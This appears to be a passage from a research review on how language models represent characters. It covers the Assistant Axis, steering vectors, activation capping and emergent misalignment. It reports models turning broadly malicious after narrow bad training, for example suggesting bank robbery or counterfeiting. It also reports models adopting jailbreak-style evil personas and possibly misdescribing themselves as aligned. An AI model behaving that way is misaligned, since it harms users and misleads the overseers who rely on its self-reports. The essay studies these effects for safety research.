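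The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors.

The first component was almost the same in all three models, with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models. On the third, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to either of theirs.

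The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at one end of the first component, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine components. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's mean activation minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. They compared this axis with the first component using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The similarity was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

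Some of the agreement between models probably comes from the shared list of roles. A list of 275 kinds of doctor would produce a different first component. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, they again found the Assistant's qualities, such as calm and conscientious, at one end and traits such as flippant and bitter at the other.

The base version of Gemma had nearly identical components. The researchers measured them by running the base model on answers that the post-trained model had written, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes the roles when it reads them, but not how often it would produce each role.

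Steering away from the Assistant doesn't lead to a single opposite character. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. With some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama adopted human and software-like identities about equally often, while Gemma adopted software-like ones more often. With stronger steering, both switched to mystical, poetic prose.

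### When conversations drift

*The Assistant Axis* also tracks the models' positions during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own workings moved it away.

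The user's latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the position of the reply. This looks more like the moody writer, for whom only the latest sentence matters, than a mixture of fixed writers, in which all the earlier text matters. The comparison is loose because the latest message in an emotional conversation usually resembles the ones before it, and because the activations also reflect the subject of the reply.

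Drift matters for safety because the models were more likely to give harmful answers when they were far from the Assistant. The researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, and then asked it a harmful one. The model's position on the axis after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second question, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default but doesn't identify the character it has moved to.

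To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping. With h for the activations and v for the axis, scaled to length one, the rule is

h ← h + max(t − h·v, 0) v.

If the position h·v is below the threshold t, the rule adds just enough of the axis to bring it up to t. Otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers set t at the 25th percentile of positions across role-play and default answers, which is close to the Assistant's average. They applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The rule reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

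This is strong evidence that the axis affects behavior. But the axis separates one default from everything else, which is much simpler than a separate direction for each character.

### Does steering one trait move others?

Studies of the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, test independence more directly. Feng and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They call the vectors approximately orthogonal, meaning close to right angles to each other, and Lambert repeats that the similarities between different dimensions are small.

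Several of the measured cosines are large. The cosine between calm and dependable is 0.75, between outgoing and careless 0.64, and between nervous and careless 0.60. Calm and careless have a cosine of −0.71, not far from the −0.84 between outgoing and solitary, which are meant to be opposites. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

The effects on behavior were more separate than these values suggest. Steering toward nervous at strength 2 raised the nervous score from 13 to 97, but the careless score only from 3 to 18. If the two vectors are about equally long, this moves the activations as far along the careless vector as steering toward careless at strength 1.2. But steering toward careless at strength 1 gives a careless score of 84, so most of what the two vectors share must be something other than carelessness.

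The side effects also added up. The inventive vector alone raised the careless score by 0.7 points, the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7, and both together raised it by 8.4. In another test, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector constant and varied the compassionate one. Agreeableness moved by up to 7.4 points and extraversion by no more than 1.2. They interpret this as causal independence, but they ran this test on only one pair of traits, and that pair did not have a large overlap.

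Other Big Five studies disagree about whether trait directions are orthogonal. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports several nearly orthogonal directions. They detected personality well, but their steering effect depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode it. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlaps, such as between agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be orthogonal made steering much weaker, so its method separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites another study, by Bhandari and colleagues, that found the Big Five directions to be dependent, so it extracts a direction for each combination of traits instead of assuming that single-trait vectors add up.

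The side effects only partly resemble human personality. Psychologists often group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism into one broad factor, and extraversion and openness into another. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), the correlations had the signs this grouping predicts in 46% of cases, and no model matched the full pattern. The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness had the predicted sign in ten models, but the one between neuroticism and conscientiousness did in only one.

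In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed within 20 points of their scores when steered alone. In 67 pairs, one trait dominated, and in 40, both lost more than 20 points.

All 40 failures involved two traits that the model rarely shows without steering. Of the 120 pairs of this kind, only 35 combined well. If each vector were an independent control, nearly all of them should have combined well. However, some traits, such as optimistic and somber, contradict each other. Zeng and colleagues also applied both vectors at full strength. For two vectors of equal length, this makes the combined vector about 1.4 times as long as either one if they are orthogonal, and twice as long if they are parallel. They didn't test random vectors of the same length as the combined ones, so some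 failures may have come from steering too strongly.

### Where the overlap comes from

The example answers used to compute two persona vectors can give them a large cosine even if the network represents the traits separately. Suppose a network represents carelessness and nervousness as perpendicular directions, but the careless answers are also slightly nervous and the nervous answers slightly careless. If each persona vector contains 0.3 units of the other trait for every unit of its own, their cosine is 0.55. This may be one reason why studies with different examples find different overlaps.

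Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. The Assistant may be another cause. Their unsteered model already scores 96 for calm and 94 for dependable, so telling it to be the opposite of either moves it away from its default. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.87 with a shared direction and have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is about 0.75. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the Assistant Axis from all ten vectors and remeasuring the cosines.

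### Clusters, a continuous space or overlapping traits

These results bear on three possible geometries.

| Geometry | How the vectors would lie | What gradual steering would do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | Tight groups of roles with gaps between them | Switch suddenly from one character to another |
| Continuous low-dimensional space | Roles spread along a few axes | Pass through coherent intermediate characters |
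| Overlapping traits | Many directions that are neither parallel nor at right angles | Change related traits together |

The small number of principal components doesn't rule out clusters. Five tight clusters need at most four components, however many roles each cluster contains. G. found two groups, one with the librarian and professor and the other with the pirate and dragon, and these match the two ends of the first component. But with only 22 characters, a gap between groups could just reflect which characters G. chose.

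Steering results favor a continuous space of characters. Feng and colleagues found that, for most traits, personality scores rose almost in a straight line with steering strength, with correlations above 0.9. If steering caused a sudden switch between two characters, the scores would jump.

However, a smooth rise can hide sudden switches in individual answers, as with the averaged curves from Bigelow and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues took an evil vector from a modified version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original model. At the most effective setting, the answers' evil scores averaged 62 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44. The highest possible standard deviation for that average is about 49, which would require every answer to score either 0 or 100. So at least three-quarters of the answers scored below 20 or above 80.

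This model is unusual because it has learned to check safety rules in its private reasoning. Zeng and colleagues saw cases where its reasoning flagged that it was heading toward harmful content, and the model then changed course. Even so, steering mostly changed how often the model gave an evil answer, not how evil each answer was. Researchers who want to know whether characters are continuous should therefore publish the full range of scores at each steering strength as well as the average.

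The continuous and overlapping geometries are compatible, and one leads to the other. If n directions lie in a space of k dimensions and n is larger than k, the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

(n/k − 1)/(n − 1).

The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between 240 trait vectors is at least 0.22 if they lie in 19 dimensions, and at least 0.50 if they lie in four. Real trait vectors also vary somewhat outside the main components, so the values in the models could be lower. But many traits can't all be independent if they share a few dimensions.

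The results suggest that characters lie in a continuous space of overlapping traits, with the Assistant near one edge. The first dimension of this space is well established in the three models, but the others vary between models. The evidence for separate clusters is weak, and the measured overlaps are evidence that not every character has an independent direction.

### A direction for any description

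The contrastive method can't show which traits are natural units, because it returns a direction for almost any trait. It subtracts the average activations for one set of answers from those for another, and the two averages are almost never identical. If a model can follow the instruction "be polite about cheese and rude about trains", a researcher can make a vector for that trait and probably steer the model with it. The "butter" formula has the same weakness, since it turns any set of texts into a component.

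Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits, some of them very specific, including several from psychotherapy. One of the five that responded most to steering in Qwen3-8B was "protocol-rigid", which describes a therapist who sticks too closely to a procedure. This result shows that the model can vary its behavior in this way, but not that the network represents protocol-rigid therapists as a distinct kind of person.

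Even evil may be a mix of several motives. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers used to build their vectors into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm done as a means to an end, out of wounded pride, for an ideal or for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout, which the researchers think is partly due to the choice of questions. Other questions could produce a vector with a different mix that would still be labeled "evil".

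The effect of an evil vector also depends on whether it was made from character descriptions, dialogue or narration. The vector made from narration raised evil scores in dialogue by 25.5 points, more than the 18.8 points from the dialogue vector. In narration, the dialogue vector raised evil scores by only 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

Different vectors can also have the same effect. If the later layers' output doesn't depend on some direction u, then adding v and adding v + u produce identical text. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that behavior doesn't determine a steering vector uniquely, and they accept that a working vector may not be the only or complete representation of its trait.

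Failing to find a vector for a trait doesn't show that the trait is absent. The original gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples that the method needs, so Zeng and colleagues had to take the vector from a modified version. The original model still responded to that vector.

A direction found without anyone naming the trait first would be better evidence for a natural unit. The first component of the role vectors comes close, because the analysis included no label for the Assistant, but people and a language model had chosen the roles. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts, don't need a list of roles or traits.

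## Is a direction inside the model a component of its output?

A component of a mixture is a probability distribution over texts, so a direction in the model's activations is not automatically a component, even if a sparse autoencoder found it without labels. Steering along a direction changes the output distribution, but often not in the way that mixing in a second distribution would.

### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

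The difference is easiest to see at the last layer. There, the network multiplies its final activations h by a matrix U, which has one row per token, to get the logits. It then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. Steering adds c·v to h and therefore adds c(Uv)ᵢ to the logit of token i. Ignoring the rescaling that most networks apply just before this step, the new probability is

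P_c(i) = P(i) e^(c(Uv)ᵢ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Steering at this layer multiplies probabilities, whereas a mixture adds them.

Suppose a model is judging a poem, and its next token must be "good", "fine" or "bad". A kind critic has the distribution P₊ over these tokens, and a harsh critic has P₋. If steering with strength c adds c·log(P₋/P₊) to each token's logit, then steering the kind critic with c = 1 gives the harsh critic's distribution. With c = ½, it gives an equal blend, in which each token's probability is proportional to √(P₊P₋).

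| Next token | Kind critic, P₊ | Harsh critic, P₋ | Equal mixture | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| "fine" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| "bad" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |

The mixture keeps both strong verdicts likely and leaves "fine" at 9%, while the blend makes "fine" more than three times as likely. A blend can give a token a higher probability than any of its components does, which a mixture can never do. If each critic gave their own favorite verdict a probability of 90.9% and the other's 0.1%, the equal blend would give "fine" a probability of 60%.

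Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that compromises of this kind are normal in a simplified model where steering adds directly to the logits. As the steering strength increases from very negative to very positive, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. The only exceptions are the tokens whose logits the vector raises most or least. They also steered eleven real language models toward concepts such as evil and joy, and the probabilities of most of the concept-related tokens they plotted peaked in the same way.

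A mixture of two fixed components can't produce such a peak if steering steadily shifts weight from one to the other, because each token's probability then only rises or only falls. A mixture of three or more can, for example if mildly evil texts first gain weight and then lose it to extremely evil ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also chose their tokens at a very high steering strength, so some peaks may lie in a range where the model no longer writes sensibly.

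### From clusters to a mixture

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues argue that clusters in the activations lead to an approximate mixture. For each of 100 behaviors, such as agreeableness and the desire for power, they took 500 desirable and 500 undesirable statements and recorded the activations of two LLaMA models at the last token of each statement. Classifiers trained on these activations distinguished the two kinds of statement with an average accuracy of 95.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 95.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

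This is good evidence that the models represent the difference between the statements, but not that their outputs have two sources. A network that imitated the moody writer would have to represent whether the latest sentence was rude, because the next sentence depends on it. A classifier could detect this from the activations almost perfectly, even though the moody writer is a single component.

The appendix next splits the activations r into a vector r₋ from the undesirable cluster and the remainder r₊ = r − r₋. This works for any r, including the activations for a kind statement. Multiplying by U gives each token a logit a + b, where a comes from r₊ and b from r₋. Softmax turns this sum into the product eᵃeᵇ/Z, so at this point the model looks like a blend.

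Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture would follow immediately only if softmax were linear. To get a sum anyway, they expand the exponential as an infinite series and sort the terms. Collecting the terms gives

eᵃ⁺ᵇ = 1 + (eᵃ − 1) + (eᵇ − 1) + (eᵃ − 1)(eᵇ − 1).

The third term depends only on the undesirable part, and dividing it by Z gives αP₋. In the appendix, the good component consists of all the other terms, including the last, which depends on both parts.

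That assignment is a choice, and it affects the answer. In the equal blend of the two critics, we can take the good logits as (2.25, 1.10, 0) and the bad ones as (0, 1.10, 2.25). The appendix's rule then gives α = 37%. If we assign the constant and the shared term to the bad component instead, α is 63%.

A more serious problem is that α can change when the model's output probabilities don't. Subtracting 1 from every good logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it raises α from 37% to 102%, which would give the good component a negative weight. Adding 1 instead lowers α to 14%. The rule also gives a negative probability to any token whose bad logit is below zero.

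The appendix does show that the bad component matters for some tokens, under a further condition. For a token typical of bad behavior, it requires

(a/b)eᵇ < η

for some small number η. The bad component's contribution to that token is then at least 1/(2 + η) times the good component's. This condition is very strict. With b = 5 and η = 1, the good logit a must be below 0.034, so nearly all of the token's score has to come from the undesirable vector. Clustering alone doesn't guarantee this.

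Even a valid split would apply only to the next token after one prompt. The elicitation theorem requires a mixture over whole texts, in which Bayes' rule updates the weights after each token. In the critics' example, the appendix's bad component supplies 0.30 of the 0.34 probability of "bad", so its weight must be 89% once the model has written "bad". The appendix would instead calculate a new α from the new activations, and the method doesn't ensure that it equals 89%. Wolf and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the clusters suggest their assumptions are relevant to real models, but the derivation doesn't establish the mixture that the theorem requires.

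### A direction that controls the weights

There is a better argument for connecting directions to components. Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, and the later layers can do more than add up logits. Suppose the activations at a middle layer contain a number ℓ, the log-odds that a certain character is writing, and the later layers compute

σ(ℓ)P₋ + (1 − σ(ℓ))P₊, where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

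Steering would then add to ℓ and change only the weights. In the critics' example, "fine" would stay at 9% at every steering strength. So whether a direction controls a component depends on what the later layers do with it.

Bigelow and colleagues derive the first half of this account. They assume that the activations are a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, one for each concept, and that a linear classifier can compute a concept's log-odds from them. Adding c·d to the activations, where d is the concept's direction, raises the log-odds by c‖d‖² regardless of the text. This is why steering appears as a constant in their formula for the model's belief in a persona. They only assume the second half, which is how the later layers turn that belief into words.

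In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) prove that a seven-layer transformer can run several tasks in parallel, check each one against the examples in the prompt, and weight each task's predictions by how well the task fits them. They construct the network by hand and don't show that training would produce it.

The persona experiments give some support to this account. A vector added at the last layer would favor the same word every time, but the persona's answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. Since steering made the persona's answer more likely overall, the later layers must have combined the vector with the question. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, which suggests that the relevant quantity is available in a particular part of the network.

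However, yes/no answers can't show whether the later layers add distributions or multiply them, because there is no third answer that could reveal a compromise. If the persona always says "yes" to a question and the alternative always says "no", the mixture says "yes" with probability σ(ℓ). If steering instead makes the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits equal to ℓ, softmax also gives "yes" a probability of σ(ℓ).

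Three possible answers would be enough to tell a mixture from a blend. The swapped-label sentiment task that Bigelow and colleagues used has three labels (positive, neutral and negative). Suppose that, for some sentence, the usual meanings give these labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the swapped meanings give them 5%, 90% and 5%. At the halfway point, the third label would stay at 5% in a mixture but rise to about 10.5% in a blend.

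### Two groups or a compromise?

Long answers would provide a stronger test because each contains many places where a compromise could appear. In an equal blend of the rude and polite writers, each sentence has a 22% chance of being rude. An equal mixture produces some texts in which about 80% of sentences are rude and others in which about 2% are. Of 20-sentence texts, 85% of those from the blend contain between three and nine rude sentences, compared with 0.4% of those from the mixture.

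To run this test on a real model, a researcher would choose a steering strength halfway between no effect and the full effect, generate a few hundred long answers to the same prompt, and score each for how strongly it shows the trait. Using the same prompt matters because steering might also work like a switch.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give a reason to expect switching. They varied activations in small steps, passed them through several layers, and measured where the layers moved neighboring activations closer together or further apart. Activations from real text lay in "basins", regions where the layers shrink differences between activations, and barriers separated these basins. In Llama models, they found separate basins for refusing and complying, and for English, Chinese and Greek.

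When Finlayson and colleagues moved activations from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese. The distance to the next basin varied, so they also tried a separate steering strength for each token. On web text unlike the text used for tuning, this made the top prediction Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The improvement is modest, but it supports the idea that steering works by moving activations into a different basin. If so, almost all answers to one prompt might change together, at a steering strength that differs between prompts.

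| What steering does | Answers to one prompt at medium strength | Effect of more steering |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a mixture's weights | Two groups, one like the unsteered answers and one like the fully steered ones | The second group grows |
| Blends the characters | One group of compromises | The whole group moves |
| Works like a switch | Nearly all of one kind | Nearly all change at once |

Two groups would not establish a mixture, because a model could blend the characters in its first sentence and then keep whatever tone that sentence happened to have. The researcher should therefore repeat the test at several strengths and check that the groups change in size but not in content. It would also help to add the vector only to the prompt, since adding it at every token of the answer might push the text further toward the character as it goes on.

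Taimeskhanov and colleagues collected roughly the right kind of samples, with 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. But the judge model recorded only whether each completion contained the concept. The share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve, which is compatible with all three rows of the table. Scoring the same completions from 0 to 100 would make them much more informative.

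Xiong and colleagues come closer to the test, though with short tasks instead of characters. They gave models a prompt that mixed examples of several tasks, such as adding two numbers and writing the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. In one case, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, leaving 2% for everything else. After the first token of an answer, models tended to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". An exact mixture would do the same, because the first token usually reveals the task.

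They also combined tasks inside Llama-3 8B by inserting a weighted average of two task vectors, which are activations that encode which task to do. Both tasks' answers became likely, as in a mixture. But irrelevant answers were more common than when the prompt mixed examples of both tasks, and the probabilities followed the chosen proportions less closely. The irrelevant answers could come from blending, or from the averaged vector being unlike any that the network normally produces.

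Even when the output is a weighted sum, the weights may not follow Bayes' rule. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network on prompts that each contained examples of only one task, then tested it on prompts that mixed two. Its probabilities roughly matched each task's share of the examples. Suppose a prompt has 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, and each task's component gives its own answers a probability of 99% and the other task's 1%. Applying Bayes' rule to the mixture in the training data would favor the first task by about 96 million to one, whereas matching the shares gives the tasks weights of 60% and 40%.

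*BILLY* (2025) merged a persona vector for a creative person with one for an environmentalist and reports answers that look like blends. The answers kept the environmentalist's structure but used more creative language, and the models judging them gave more points to creativity than to environmentalism. However, one person could be both creative and an environmentalist, so opposites such as kind and cruel would be a harder test.

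Average scores, such as those from Feng and colleagues, don't resolve the question, because a rise of five points could mean five points in every answer or 50 points in a tenth of them. The evil scores from Zeng and colleagues are more informative. Most were very low or very high, which is evidence against a simple blend. But the reported average and standard deviation don't separate differences between questions from differences among answers to the same question, so a switch that flips at a different strength for each question could produce these scores as easily as a mixture could.

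## Do unwanted traits come and go as one unit?

A steering vector can change a single trait, but an ill-behaved component would link several traits. Suppose the rude writer from the earlier example also lies in half of its sentences, while the polite writer lies in 1%. Before any text, the chance that the next sentence is a lie is 5.9%. After a sentence known only to be rude, the rude writer's weight rises to 0.82, so the chance that the next sentence is a lie rises to 41%. Deleting the rude writer would remove both its rudeness and its frequent lying, and leave the polite writer's sentences unchanged.

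If a real model has such a component, evidence of one bad trait should bring out the others, and removing the component should leave the model's other characters intact.

### From bad code to bad character

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples, looks like the first of these effects, with training in place of a prompt. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a survey taken before the result was published, in which experts found it highly unexpected. Few people seem to have predicted the result from the idea of a bad character, however well that idea explains it now.

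Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. In each domain, they trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers, whether obvious or subtle, caused broad misalignment, so narrow training alone isn't the cause. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

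They also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it replies, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward, being a single number, conveys much less about a character than a written answer does, but misalignment still emerged. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a character it was playing, such as a "bad boy persona". This suggests that the training drew on something the model already had.

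Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained each of four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then sampled 30 answers from each model to each of eight open-ended questions, and between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good answers from the same domains, at most 0.4% were misaligned.

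Most answers from the misaligned models were therefore not misaligned. The bad character might be present in every conversation but misbehave only occasionally, or it might take over some conversations and misbehave in most of its answers. The difference matters for the elicitation bounds because, if a good answer scores +1 and a bad one −1, a character that misbehaves in 25% of its answers averages +0.5 and doesn't count as ill-behaved in Wolf and colleagues' sense.

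A researcher could tell these cases apart by asking all eight questions in one conversation and checking whether bad answers cluster. The table compares two invented models with the same overall rate of bad answers.

| | Always present, bad in 25% of answers | Present in 30% of conversations, bad in 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is bad | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that an answer is bad if the previous one was | 25% | 78% |
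| Conversations with no bad answer | 10% | 65% |

In the right-hand column, the other conversations have a 1% rate of bad answers. Vetter and colleagues sampled answers separately, so their reported rates are compatible with either column. Bad answers could also cluster to some extent if a model kept the tone of its last answer, as the moody writer does. The researcher should therefore check whether one bad answer still makes another more likely after several good ones.

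### Why latent 10 is a "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they call latents, to find what the training had changed inside GPT-4o. They had trained the autoencoder on the model's middle-layer activations for pre-training text. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after training it on wrong answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. Each latent's number is its rank. They then steered the model with 1,000 of the latents that had risen most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

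Latent 10 had the strongest effect. The pre-training passages that activate it most are usually toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It also activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misalignment. Among the models compared, its activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

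Latent 10 is a better candidate for a natural unit than a persona vector, since no one named the trait in advance. But people chose it from the list for its effect on misalignment, and the other nine latents make the case less clear. Several of them respond to sarcasm or ridicule, and their directions overlap but are not the same. The latents also produce different misbehavior. Latent 10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

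The trained models differed in similar ways. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single latent. The bad traits spread together, but in proportions that depended on the training data. Wolf and colleagues' framework can accommodate this by combining all bad sources into one component, though the mix of sources in it would differ from model to model.

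Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Misalignment on other topics first appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. This doesn't fit the idea that the model treats each example as the work of a separate author and learns how common the bad authors are, because misalignment should then rise in proportion to the share of wrong answers. Latent 10 was already more active at 5% wrong answers, when the tests found no misalignment.

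These thresholds make more sense if, as Marks and colleagues suppose, the model treats all the examples as evidence about a single Assistant. A malicious character would rarely give 19 correct answers out of 20, so a few wrong answers among many right ones are weak evidence of malice. Training may also have been too short for the model to reach the proportions that an ideal learner would.

### What retraining removes

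Misalignment was easier to remove than to produce. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

Retraining could remove most of the general malice but less of the insecure coding, even though the two had appeared together. At the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some other misbehavior also stayed above its original level.

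*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found the same almost immediate return to good behavior, but a difference in response length explained most of it. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A fast recovery may therefore depend on a superficial feature of the data, and doesn't prove that training has deleted a character.

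### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search for features in their four models, using the models trained on good answers for comparison. They steered with each of 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as manipulation or mockery, and 25 caused misalignment. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. The strongest features in the other three models reached 35%, 25% and 16%.

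For comparison, steering each model with 50 random features from the same lists of large changes produced no more than 0.2% misaligned answers on average, so merely disturbing the activations isn't enough to cause misalignment.

Different features produced different misaligned characters. On the same prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 9B produced a demand for worldwide worship, another produced rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced rhetoric for mobilizing a crowd. The features that were best at causing misalignment were also not always the ones that reversed it. Steering away from the strongest feature in Gemma 2 didn't reliably restore good behavior across domains, but steering away from the worship feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1%.

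Strengthening a good feature also reduced misalignment. In the Llama model trained on harmful medical answers, steering toward a feature associated with claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23% to 1.7%. If restoring the Assistant is enough, the misalignment may be a departure from one default character rather than the work of a separate misaligned character.

To look for the origin of the features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts on many subjects. The models' training data are not public, so the researchers used an open collection of similar web pages instead. A match doesn't prove that such documents created the feature.

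To test whether the documents could cause misalignment, they matched each one with a suitable user prompt, cleaned up the text and trained models on the pairs. Misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and where the rate was highest, about a third of all answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents made up to 11% of answers misaligned, and the models stayed coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect.

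Vetter and colleagues suggest that training attaches a character the model already knows to the Assistant role. On this view, a villainous reply to a user's question is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. The experiment doesn't settle this, however, because the successful examples differed from the web documents in style as well as format.

### Is general misbehavior just easier to learn?

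According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer an account that doesn't need a character, arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. One possible reason is that a network has to recognize the topic to give bad advice only about medicine, but not to give bad advice about everything. Training that uses only medical questions does nothing to discourage the broader behavior.

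The necessary change can be very small. As Wang and colleagues report, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a rank-one adapter on a single matrix in the network. For an input x, such an adapter adds

b(a · x),

where a and b are learned vectors. The addition always lies along b, and the input affects only its size and sign. So little training could hardly teach a model a whole villain, but it could activate one that the model had already learned. It could equally well activate a general tendency to cause harm.

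Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different bad datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues show that this similarity depends on the format of the training data. In an OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

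This counts against one evil character behind every case as much as it does against a single bad direction. It seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that latent 10 was active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on code. But they studied a different model, and a direction computed from average activations combines everything that changed. Two such directions could share a toxic component and still have a cosine near zero if their other components opposed each other.

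Li, Dai and colleagues also dispute that training switches a model to an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The further a prompt was from that average, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models instructed to be evil showed no such trend. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model, so it overstates how well distance predicts a single answer.

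A character can produce uneven misbehavior even if training raises its log-odds by the same amount on every question. Suppose its log-odds are −4 on one question and −7 on another, and training adds 4 nats to both. Its weight becomes 50% on the first question but only about 5% on the second. If a uniform rise explains the unevenness, the same questions should bring out the most misbehavior whatever the training data. On the distance account, those questions should differ between datasets.

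The three advice datasets are of limited use for this comparison because they resemble one another, and open-ended questions lie closer to all of them. The models trained on insecure code are more informative because a question's distance from their training data predicted misbehavior without being strongly linked to how open-ended the question was. This favors an effect that depends on the training data over a uniform rise in one character's weight.

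Traits that aren't harmful in themselves can also help distinguish the accounts. A model that learns to play a villain should also pick up the villain's voice and self-image, but a model that learns a general tendency to harm need not. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tested self-image by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting harmful models described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful answers. The second group doesn't fit well with the idea of one consistent villain, although a dishonest villain might also describe itself as aligned.

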